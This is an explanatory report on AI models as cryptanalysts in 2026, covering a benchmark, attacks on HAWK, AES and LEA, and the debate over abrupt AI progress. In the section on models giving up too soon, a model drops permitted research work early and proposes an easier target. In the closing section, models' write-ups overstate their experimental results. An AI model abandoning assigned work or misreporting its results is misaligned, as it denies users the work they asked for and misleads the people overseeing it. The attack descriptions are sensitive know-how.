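The RSA scare started without a paper. The Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 reported in *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) that cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT on 17 November. An industry commentator noticed that its online programme had included a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, which the organisers later renamed "Discussion". On 25 November Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" in cryptanalysis, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Within days this became a rumour that AI had found a fast way to factor.

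Other events seemed to confirm it. CIRG, a previously unknown group of 21 cryptographers, appeared on 29 November. The next day, Elon Musk wrote that he had "heard this from a few people", and The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim.

The truth came out partly because someone guessed the title behind a published hash. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's main paper so he could later prove he had known about the paper. According to Tsai, Michael DeBono used AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. The hash function was sound, but it can't protect an input that someone can guess.

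The title was about lattices, and so were all four papers Anthropic released later that day. Martin calls the social-media claims about RSA false. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and CIRG member, said some of the speculation was exaggerated and some completely wrong.

But the rumours had some basis. Aaronson had been right about a major theoretical result. He had also heard of attacks that would be an immediate danger, and wrote that he couldn't trace or dismiss those stories. The two companies' statement of 5 December gave them some support, but it didn't name any systems, so the public still can't tell how much of the rumour was true.

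People can settle a claimed break faster when they can run the attack. The program that broke SIKE returned the secret key, which left little room for dispute. Nobody could run Chen's algorithm, because it needed a large quantum computer, so experts had to find the mistake by reading. Computer-checked proofs now offer another way to settle such claims. Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a proof checker that would have rejected a false step like the ninth step of Chen's algorithm.

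### The jumps that remain

Counting only breaks that come with a working program or a proof that has survived checking excludes false alarms. The NIST competition then allows a rough estimate of how often large jumps occur. About 49 entries survived the first round, and at least two of them, SIKE and Rainbow, lost more than fifty bits of security in a single step within five years. That is 4%, but with so few cases, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.5% to 14%.

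The rate of breaks is probably lower for old, heavily studied systems with wide security margins, because many recorded breaks were of new schemes or schemes with thin margins. Unpublished failures make breaking a system look easier than it is, but secret and undiscovered attacks make it look harder, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Earlier warnings shrink a jump such as Rainbow's when one measures it in years, but not when one measures it in bits.

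## AI systems as cryptanalysts

AI models make it easier to count failed attacks as well as successful ones, because a researcher can give the same model many schemes and a time limit. In July 2026 one group published a benchmark of this kind, and Anthropic published attacks from longer searches on a few well-known targets.

### The benchmark

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) has 191 tasks, each on a different cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes lost in one of four NIST competitions. The researchers, three of whom work at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download.

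Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that people had already broken in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, all but four of which had no practical attack that the researchers could find in the literature. The models attacked each of these schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains targets with known attacks that take far too long to run, such as seven-round AES.

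Each model received a scheme's source code and had two hours to write a program that recovered a key, forged a message or won some other precisely defined game. A separate program held the secrets, and the checker ran each finished attack against new secrets. An attack that only had to tell two cases apart needed to succeed in at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts. Each model had two tries at every task, and one success was enough.

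| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easiest version | Tier 2, hardest weakened version | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% for the middle version, 16.9% for the hardest | 8.9% |

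The last column corresponds to 6 to 12 schemes per model, and 14 different schemes in all. Most of these successes provide little information about mathematics, because ten of the 14 schemes were broken through programming errors in the designers' sample code and two more through gaps in the written specification. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the key from one version of SpoC, which encrypts messages for small devices. SpoC normally scrambles its internal state before processing any data, but this version skips that step if the message is empty. An attacker who asks for two encryptions, one of an empty message, can work out the whole internal state and run the scrambling backwards to get the key.

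KINDI is a public-key scheme that leaves out a standard safety check to save time. Its designers offered a proof that the check was unnecessary because only one encrypted message could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered messages can lead to the same key, and used the receiver's reactions to these messages to recover the private key.

Both breaks were complete, and neither needed elaborate mathematics. They are good evidence that serious flaws can survive in schemes few people have examined closely, but they involve only two of 142 schemes.

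### Memory and reasoning

The Tier 1 results are harder to interpret because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the attacks. The benchmark's rules forbade searching for them online, and the researchers checked the logs of successful runs for signs of recall, which were sometimes obvious. On the old cipher FEAL, the Claude models named the published attack before reading much of the code. On another scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks existed but that it "must work from first principles".

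A better control was AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean competition. Cryptographers published an efficient attack on its central component in May 2026, after all of the models' disclosed training cutoffs. The attack applies when someone reuses a secret with several different public values, and it gets harder with fewer values. The published method succeeds with only 11 values in about 33 hours.

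No model found that method, which contains the new idea that made the human attack so strong. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 did devise a simple attack that the paper does not use. They combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out, which worked with 25 values. No model succeeded with 15.

### More time and newer models

Three Tier 1 schemes, including SIKE, resisted all five models for two hours. The researchers then raised the limit to sixteen hours per task for Mythos 5, and its Tier 1 score rose from 42 schemes to 47. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours, using Castryck and Decru's attack. In Tier 2, it solved 57 tasks it had failed before. In about 49 of them, it had already found the weakness during the shorter run and used the extra time to build a working attack.

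Scores also rose sharply between models. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 Tier 1 schemes and Sonnet 4.6 broke 34. Part of that jump comes from the scoring, because Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right weakness but could not turn it into a working program, and the benchmark gives no credit for that.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's longer searches used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly. The first target was HAWK, a signature scheme in NIST's current competition. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. In HAWK, one of the lattices is the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and the secret key is a basis for this grid. The public key reveals the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them, but not which way they point.

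In two dimensions, the secret basis might be (2, 1) and (5, 3). The public key would then consist of 5 (2² + 1²), 34 (5² + 3²) and 13 (2 × 5 + 1 × 3). Adding x copies of the first vector to y copies of the second gives a vector with squared length

5x² + 26xy + 34y²

The attacker wants combinations of length 1, because they point along the grid's axes. Here x = 3 and y = −1 gives one such combination, and x = −5 and y = 2 gives another. Anyone who knows both can sign in the owner's name. To break HAWK-512, an attacker has to solve the same problem in 1,024 dimensions.

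A symmetry of a lattice moves it onto itself, as swapping the two axes does for a square grid. The public key hides all but a few of the lattice's symmetries. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one more symmetry could work in half as many dimensions, which would halve the bits of security.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes the symmetry that Claude found. HAWK's vectors are made of polynomials with n coefficients, where n is the number in the version's name. Earlier attacks studied the effect of replacing X with 1/X. The new attack replaces X with −X, which reverses the sign of every second coefficient, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (1, −2, 3, −4). If B is the secret basis written as a matrix, and B′ is the same matrix after the sign changes, then V = B⁻¹B′ describes a hidden symmetry.

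The attacker knows neither B nor B′, but V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions to these equations form an n-dimensional lattice, half the dimension of the original, and V is one of its n + 2 shortest vectors. This lattice is nearly a plain grid, with slightly fewer than half of its axes stretched by √2. A known method can find the shortest vectors of such a lattice by searching only n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time, and a simple test then identifies V among them.

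Searching β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, β falls from 211 to 129, which reduces the number of steps from about 2⁶² to 2³⁸. (Anthropic's announcement gives the starting figure as 2⁶⁴ instead of 2⁶².) Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each within a few hours on a 96-core server.

HAWK-512 is the smaller of the two versions meant for real use. Its designers estimated that an attack would take 2¹⁵⁰ logic gates, but the new attack provably needs at most 2¹⁰⁸. That loss of 42 bits equals 84 years of hardware progress. A less rigorous estimate puts the number of gates near 2⁸¹. The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys remain impractical to break. By the formula above, breaking HAWK-512 takes about 2³⁷ times as much work as breaking the challenge version, or tens of millions of years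 on the same server.

According to Anthropic, finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at its prices for the model. Several copies of Claude worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and after exchanging messages both agreed it worked. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

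In Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*, Thomas Espitau, a cryptographer who has published research on HAWK, calls the attack possibly the most significant cryptanalytic result of the year. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security, but its main attractions were speed and small size. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement (Saarinen 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*).

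Soon afterwards, on 30 July, two human researchers posted an attack that reaches a similar lattice by a different method (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*). For HAWK-512, it searches 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Claude's attack and 513 for the best earlier method with a proof. HAWK would therefore probably have lost some security that summer even without AI, though less than it did.

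### Meeting in the middle of AES

The second target was seven-round AES, and the attack was a type called meet-in-the-middle. Suppose someone encrypts a message twice, with two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 2¹¹² attempts. An attacker who knows both the message and the final ciphertext can instead encrypt the message under every possible first key and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the ciphertext under every possible second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes only about 2⁵⁷ steps, but the table is enormous.

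For AES, the table describes the four middle rounds. The attacker feeds in 256 inputs that differ only in one byte and records one byte of each output. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible sequences of 256 bytes, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2²⁰⁰ of them. Later research greatly reduced the number that the table has to hold. The attacker then guesses the nine bytes of key material needed to undo the outer rounds. If the guess is correct, the sequence appears in the table, which almost certainly doesn't happen with a wrong guess.

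In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir found a way to ignore one unknown key byte that only changes the order of a sequence, by storing how often each value occurs instead of the order. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe a similar technique that Claude found and named the Möbius bridge. It deals with an unknown byte on the other side of the stored table. This byte acts through the S-box, which AES uses to replace one byte with another. The S-box follows a short algebraic formula, and Claude found ratios of sums in which the unknown byte cancels out.

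That leaves eight bytes to guess, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. At first, computing the ratios took about 2^19 table lookups per entry, which cancelled the whole reduction. Further tricks cut the lookups to about 2^8.6 per entry. The total work fell from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts.

The victim still has to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which remains most of the work according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). This encryption already took more work than the attacker's computation before the improvement, so the total work of attacker and victim has hardly changed.

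### How large the gains were

After these two results, Anthropic tried other targets. The table lists what it reported, with HAWK-512 for comparison.

| Target | Part attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | Whole scheme | 2¹⁵⁰ | At most 2¹⁰⁸ | At least 42 |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ | Under an hour on a desktop | About 39 or more |
| Serpent | 6 of 32 rounds | 2⁹⁰ | Practical | Not published |
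| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2⁹⁹ | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 8 to 10 |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | Not stated | Not stated | Less than 10 times faster | Under 3.4 |

LEA is an international standard cipher for devices with little computing power. The 39-bit figure assumes a sixteen-core desktop and counts each processor cycle as a full unit of work, so the true loss is probably larger. The attack also needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages, whereas the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs. The break is as abrupt as many historical ones, but it does not extend to the full 24-round cipher.

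Other groups obtained results for much less money. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by researchers including Xiaoyun Wang, whose team broke MD5 in 2004. Their AI agents produced thirteen practical attacks on weakened versions of Keccak, the basis of the SHA-3 hash standard, and on hash functions built from AES. One attack solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years, finding a collision for a six-round version of Keccak. The AI models cost less than $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks.

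Saarinen's experiments with AI led to an attack on some versions of McEliece encryption, which relies on error-correcting codes. The attack recovered the keys of five puzzles from a contest that ended in 2024. The hardest of the five had a nominal security level of 252 bits and took about six minutes on a laptop. The hardest puzzle solved during the contest was rated at 83 bits. But these ratings assume a crude brute-force attack, so they overstate the jump. Saarinen has no evidence that the attack works on Classic McEliece, the version that became an international standard.

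Olejnik, later joined by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, looked for errors in published designs. One was an electronic voting protocol that lets voters create fake receipts so that nobody can force them to reveal their vote. The fake receipts were statistically distinguishable from real ones. Another was a commitment scheme, in which users fix a value and reveal it later. Its checking rule allowed a multiplier of zero, which reduced the equation being checked to 0 = 0 and let a cheater reveal any value. In both cases a small oversight defeated the whole design, with no gradual loss of security beforehand.

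Most gains on heavily studied ciphers were modest, and the large gains came on newer schemes or weakened versions. None of these attacks endangers a standard in use today, though the unpublished weaknesses confirmed in December may.

The list doesn't give a success rate, because the experimenters chose the targets and mostly reported what worked. Anthropic describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found, but doesn't say how many other searches failed. Failed searches also raise the cost of each success. If ten searches cost $100,000 each and only one succeeded, that success would have cost $1 million. The benchmark does count failures, but most of its schemes are rejected competition entries, which have received less scrutiny than the winners.

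### Models that gave up too soon

A failed search is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to attack AES, it found nothing and wrote that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to require new ideas and made some progress on six-round AES.

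The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds. Over the next three days, Claude looked for simple attacks and proposed switching to an easier cipher. The researcher sent three short messages during that time, telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing but giving no cryptographic advice. The Möbius bridge appeared after those three days, and the finished attack a few days later.

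Liu and colleagues use the term "authority hallucination" for a model's habit of abandoning an entire route after reading a paper that says it is blocked, when only one version is blocked. For example, when tested on AIMer in the benchmark, Opus 4.7 recalled textbook estimates of the work required and dropped an approach that Opus 4.8 later used successfully.

Developers' safeguards also prevent researchers from measuring some of what models can do. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the cryptanalysis tasks.

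### Checking the results

Claude took about a week to find the AES attack. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish and produces a key that either works or doesn't.

Nobody can run an attack of 2⁸⁹ steps, so Nasr and Carlini tested the AES attack in pieces. They proved that the correct key always produces a match, and used Lean to confirm that wrong keys rarely do. They also timed the two operations that make up most of the work, and ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. On full-sized seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys after skipping the two stages too large to run.

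Matthew Green argued on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. The proof assistant Lean helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem it checked is the relevant one. Liu and colleagues avoid much of this work by choosing targets small enough to attack in full. Anyone can verify a collision in milliseconds, and a valid one is strong evidence that the reasoning behind the attack was sound, at least for the weakened version of the hash function.

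AI can also speed up checking. When Nelson and colleagues announced their polynomial-time attack on HAWK in June, Saarinen implemented it in two days with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using a few hundred prompts. Of 2,467 attempts on polynomials with 8 coefficients, 17 passed the crucial stage, but none of the 51 attempts with 16 coefficients did. The attack could run in polynomial time only if the number of attempts needed grew slowly with the size of the key, but a quantity that governs that number rose from 242 to 87,330 when the size doubled. Saarinen traced the problem to the last of the paper's four unproven assumptions.

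## From one broken problem to AI capability in general

The attacks on SIKE and MD5 each made one problem much easier. Someone who expects AI to improve abruptly could generalise from them in four steps:

1. A single insight has sometimes made one problem vastly easier overnight.
2. The capability of AI systems also depends on algorithms, and a single insight could improve those algorithms just as much.
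3. A large improvement in one algorithm would raise the capability of the whole system.
4. An abrupt rise in AI capability would therefore have precedents.

The historical claim is well supported, since the attack on SIKE alone removed at least 65 bits of security. But many such attacks exploited structure that designers had built in, such as SIKE's published torsion points or the easy list inside a Merkle–Hellman key. The general problems behind the two schemes stayed as hard as before. Writing software and translating a novel have no such built-in structure. They may still have shortcuts, but cryptanalysis gives little reason to expect them.

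### Who expects a jump

The best-known texts on abrupt AI progress don't base their case on cryptanalysis. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, began collecting arguments because years of debate had changed few minds. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the abrupt scenario as one where a single key insight turns brute-force pattern matchers into true intelligence, with no gradual progress in between.

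Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated the question online in 2021. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution. A modest number of genes separates humans from chimpanzees, but only humans build nuclear plants, so he concludes that some small changes in design must bring large gains in many fields at once. He also cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, which he says broke the trend in Go even though little in it was new. In his view, a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have far less than 95% of the ability it would have with all 20.

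SIKE is an example of this. Petit's 2017 attack contained much of the idea behind the break, but it did not weaken SIKE until Castryck and Decru added Kani's theorem.

Yudkowsky also argues from feedback, using the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the one before, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while at 0.999 times it shrinks by about the same factor. An AI that helps to improve AI could cross a similar threshold. Breaking one cryptosystem doesn't make the codebreaker steadily better at breaking others, so the history of cryptanalysis provides almost no evidence about this mechanism.

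Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build nuclear plants, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so AI's usefulness should improve more smoothly. He also expects larger jumps in fields where people have spent little money. He guesses that progress in Go would look regular after accounting for DeepMind's spending, though he admits he doesn't know the details. He expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars in research by the time AI transforms the economy.

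Isogeny-based cryptography was a small field, which fits Christiano's argument. Elliptic curves had received far more scrutiny. If elliptic curves are what Anthropic and OpenAI weakened in late 2026, as the evidence suggests, heavy investment protects less against jumps than he thinks.

Christiano's position is compatible with fast change. His essay *Takeoff speeds* predicts only that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the 2021 debate he imagined AI doubling the speed of all AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into one year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress, which people often conflate here, because progress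 can be very fast without any single large step.

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump around the arrival of AGI and found none of them convincing. One, which resembles the argument from cryptanalysis, is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will make enormous progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple innovations turned out to cause discontinuities that it had missed in its search.

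Cryptanalysis, which AI Impacts had not examined, provides some evidence that simple innovations can cause jumps in software capability, but none about whether intelligence is simple.

Some people in online discussions frame the argument in terms of growth rates. AI systems may solve some essential subproblem with an exponential algorithm where a polynomial one would do. Finding the better algorithm would then cause a jump, and developers could use it immediately on machines they already own. Robert's attack on SIKE is a precedent for a change of this size in the growth rate. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a better growth rate may not help in practice, since it doesn't speed up any problem that a computer can store. A useful precedent has to make problems of the size people already face much easier.

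### Partial credit

Suppose someone has to guess a hidden string of 20 letters. If the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", they may have to try all 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2⁹⁴. If each guess also gets a score for the number of letters in the right place, 520 guesses are more than enough, because the guesser can settle one letter at a time. Progress is steady with scores, but without them nothing seems to happen until someone guesses the whole string.

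Cipher designers try to remove anything an attacker could use to score how close a guess is to the right key. Decrypting an AES message with 127 of the 128 key bits correct gives nonsense. But training an AI model depends on a score. The training program repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of text and slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model to reduce it. A model halfway through training is worse than the finished one, but it still writes recognisable text.

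Partial success also has commercial value in AI. A mediocre coding assistant has customers, whereas a thief can't sell an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Christiano expected assistants to start out poor and improve gradually. AI Impacts offers a theoretical reason for value for money to rise smoothly even when a technical measure jumps. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get a much better gun for a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change.

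However, steady progress in training a model doesn't guarantee steady progress in inventing training methods. A new method might depend on one idea that a researcher either has or doesn't have.

Thresholds can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Grace gives the example of transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but for a long time none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing it. Once they had the range, in 1919, the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest regular liner.

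AI agents face a similar threshold on long projects. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 100-step project without an error only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A gain of about five percentage points per step would therefore look like a dramatic change to someone who counts only finished projects.

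### How few ideas explain progress in language models

The most direct evidence on whether AI algorithms improve in jumps comes from studies of language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 14 bits.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which ideas were responsible for the progress. They trained small models, with between 1.6 and 29 million adjustable numbers, and removed individual improvements to see how much more computation the models needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together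 gave only 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped.

Two changes became more valuable as computation grew. The first replaced LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time, with Transformers, which compare all the pieces of a passage with each other. The second replaced the "Kaplan" rule with the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. The table gives the estimated gains at 2023 levels of training computation.

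| Change | Factor saved | Bits | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

These results support the idea that AI depends on rare insights. Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress "more punctuated" than smooth exponential trends would suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes in architecture.

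But the Transformer was a small jump by the standards of cryptanalysis. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage at 2017 budgets as a factor of about 77, and other estimates range from 20 to 60. A factor of 77 is just over six bits, or about 12 years of hardware progress. The attack on SIKE removed at least ten times as many bits.

Whether the Transformer counts as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure depends on which trend it is compared with. Ho's team found that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.83 a year, a rate at which a factor of 77 takes about four years, but the Transformer itself raised that average. The changes in the third row of the table contributed a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years. At that rate, a factor of 77 would have taken about 50 years.

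Much of the Transformer's benefit also arrived gradually. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of recent Transformers over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because developers spend more on computation. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. One sudden idea can therefore produce measured progress that is smooth for years. The closest parallel in cryptanalysis is the number field sieve, which saved little computation on the numbers people could factor in the 1990s but saves far more on longer ones.

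*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two formulas for an AI system's capability C, given the quality of its algorithms A and the computation used to train it T:

C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

The first formula is the usual assumption. The second is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. If A and T are both 10, each formula gives 100. If A then jumps to 1,000, the first formula gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100. Doubling T to 20 raises the second figure to 400, compared with 200 if A had stayed at 10. In this case, the benefit of better algorithms appears only as computation grows, much as Shor's algorithm has been limited by the available hardware.

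Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones. A developer then has to spend a lot of money to find out whether the idea works. Castryck and Decru, by contrast, could test their idea on a small puzzle in four minutes.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The fitted curves start at about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, while the 2023 budgets were more than a million times larger, at 1.3 × 10²². Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Ho's team had tested for changes in growth rate and found their effect negligible, but it fitted curves to published results instead of running controlled experiments. The *Economics* paper overstates the evidence for scale dependence by calling it conclusive.

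A factor of 6.5 between the two estimates of total progress remains unexplained, and the experiments leave out recent advances such as models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this advance improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, or 3.3 bits, though it also made them much more expensive to run.

A single idea can contribute far less than that. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, a training method from October 2024 that the article lists as a deep contribution, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of one third of a bit. But a small model might not show the full value of an idea that works better at scale.

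Outsiders may also see a jump where a company made many small advances. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may be able to keep its innovations from the rest of the industry. If it privately makes ten small improvements and releases them in one model, the public sees one large improvement.

### Averaging over 100 tasks

Suppose an AI system performs 100 different tasks that each take an hour. Hardware doubles in speed every two years, so every task gains half a bit a year. The table compares three sudden improvements in software.

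| Improvement | Average gain per task | Equivalent hardware progress | Time to do all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task becomes 2⁶⁵ times faster | 0.65 bits | 1.3 years | 99 hours |
| Half the tasks become 16 times faster | 2 bits | 4 years | 53 hours |
| Every task becomes 77 times faster | 6.3 bits | 12.5 years | 78 minutes |

A gain the size of SIKE's equals 130 years of hardware progress on the task itself, but only 1.3 years when averaged over 100 tasks. It matters even less to someone who needs all 100 tasks done, because the other 99 take as long as before. If each task originally took an hour, the gain saves about one hour in total, the same as about eleven days of hardware progress.

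Grace had a similar intuition, that the top speed of Volkswagens should be jumpier than that of all cars, which should be jumpier than that of all transport. The AI Impacts data fit this to some extent. The 16 trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. But Grace wasn't sure the intuition was right. A narrow trend can improve steadily below the overall record and then overtake it, so that the overall record suddenly starts improving faster. Rockets may have done this to the records for altitude and land speed.

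One reply is that a general method improves many tasks at once, as in the last two rows of the table. The Transformer was such a method, and Yudkowsky uses the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to argue that more exist. Some ideas in cryptanalysis are also fairly general, but their effects vary widely. For example, the work of Wang's team weakened MD5 far more than SHA-1.

*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* suggests another way many gains could coincide. It treats AI's help with AI research as a series of S-curves, one for each kind of work. An S-curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If the steep parts come at different times, the total rises smoothly, but if many come together, it rises sharply. They could come together if developers fix a single weakness that holds back many kinds of work, such as unreliability over long projects.

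### One benchmark and an index

Recent AI scores show how much averaging matters. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

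The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, moved much less. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points. Epoch AI's November newsletter listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, up from a previous high of 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled a little over four months of progress. A ten-year discontinuity, the smallest that AI Impacts counts, would have required a jump of about 140 points.

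Fable 5.2 was still ahead of the trend, and the trend itself is fast. The index is evidence against a sudden jump in overall capability in November, but not against rapid change.

A percentage score can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a model's underlying ability is x and its score is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common formula for test scores. If x rises by the same amount each month and takes the score from 1% in March to 70.3% in November, the score is 7% in June, 23% in August and 54% in October. The score rises faster in autumn only because the model has reached the steep part of the curve.

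Developers also work directly on tests that look solvable. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, scores rise sharply once researchers realise that their current techniques can improve them. New benchmarks tend to start with low scores because their designers choose tasks that existing models fail.

How people run a test can matter as much as the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a change in the test setup that raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public part of an ARC test from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official program had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its record of earlier actions. The new setup kept the reasoning and condensed the older record, which also cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted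 to OpenAI's models.

Part of such a gain comes from removing a handicap. But the case also shows that a software change can abruptly improve an existing model's performance on one kind of task, without new training or hardware.

Epoch's index doesn't show which tasks matter most. A model that suddenly learned to break elliptic curves could cause enormous damage while its score on a general index barely rose. When Christiano suggested measuring the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano proposed tracking how fast the computation needed for a given task falls, which is essentially how cryptographers measure attacks, but that doesn't show which tasks matter most either.

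### Testing AI on AI research

A jump on one task would affect many others if that task were AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The tested models had never seen the SDPO paper. They could design their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

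The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO gives, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had prior knowledge of SDPO, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

MINT Research also describes CRUX, a Princeton project that compares agents' work with unpublished human research. The agents did the engineering, but the human authors rejected the resulting papers.

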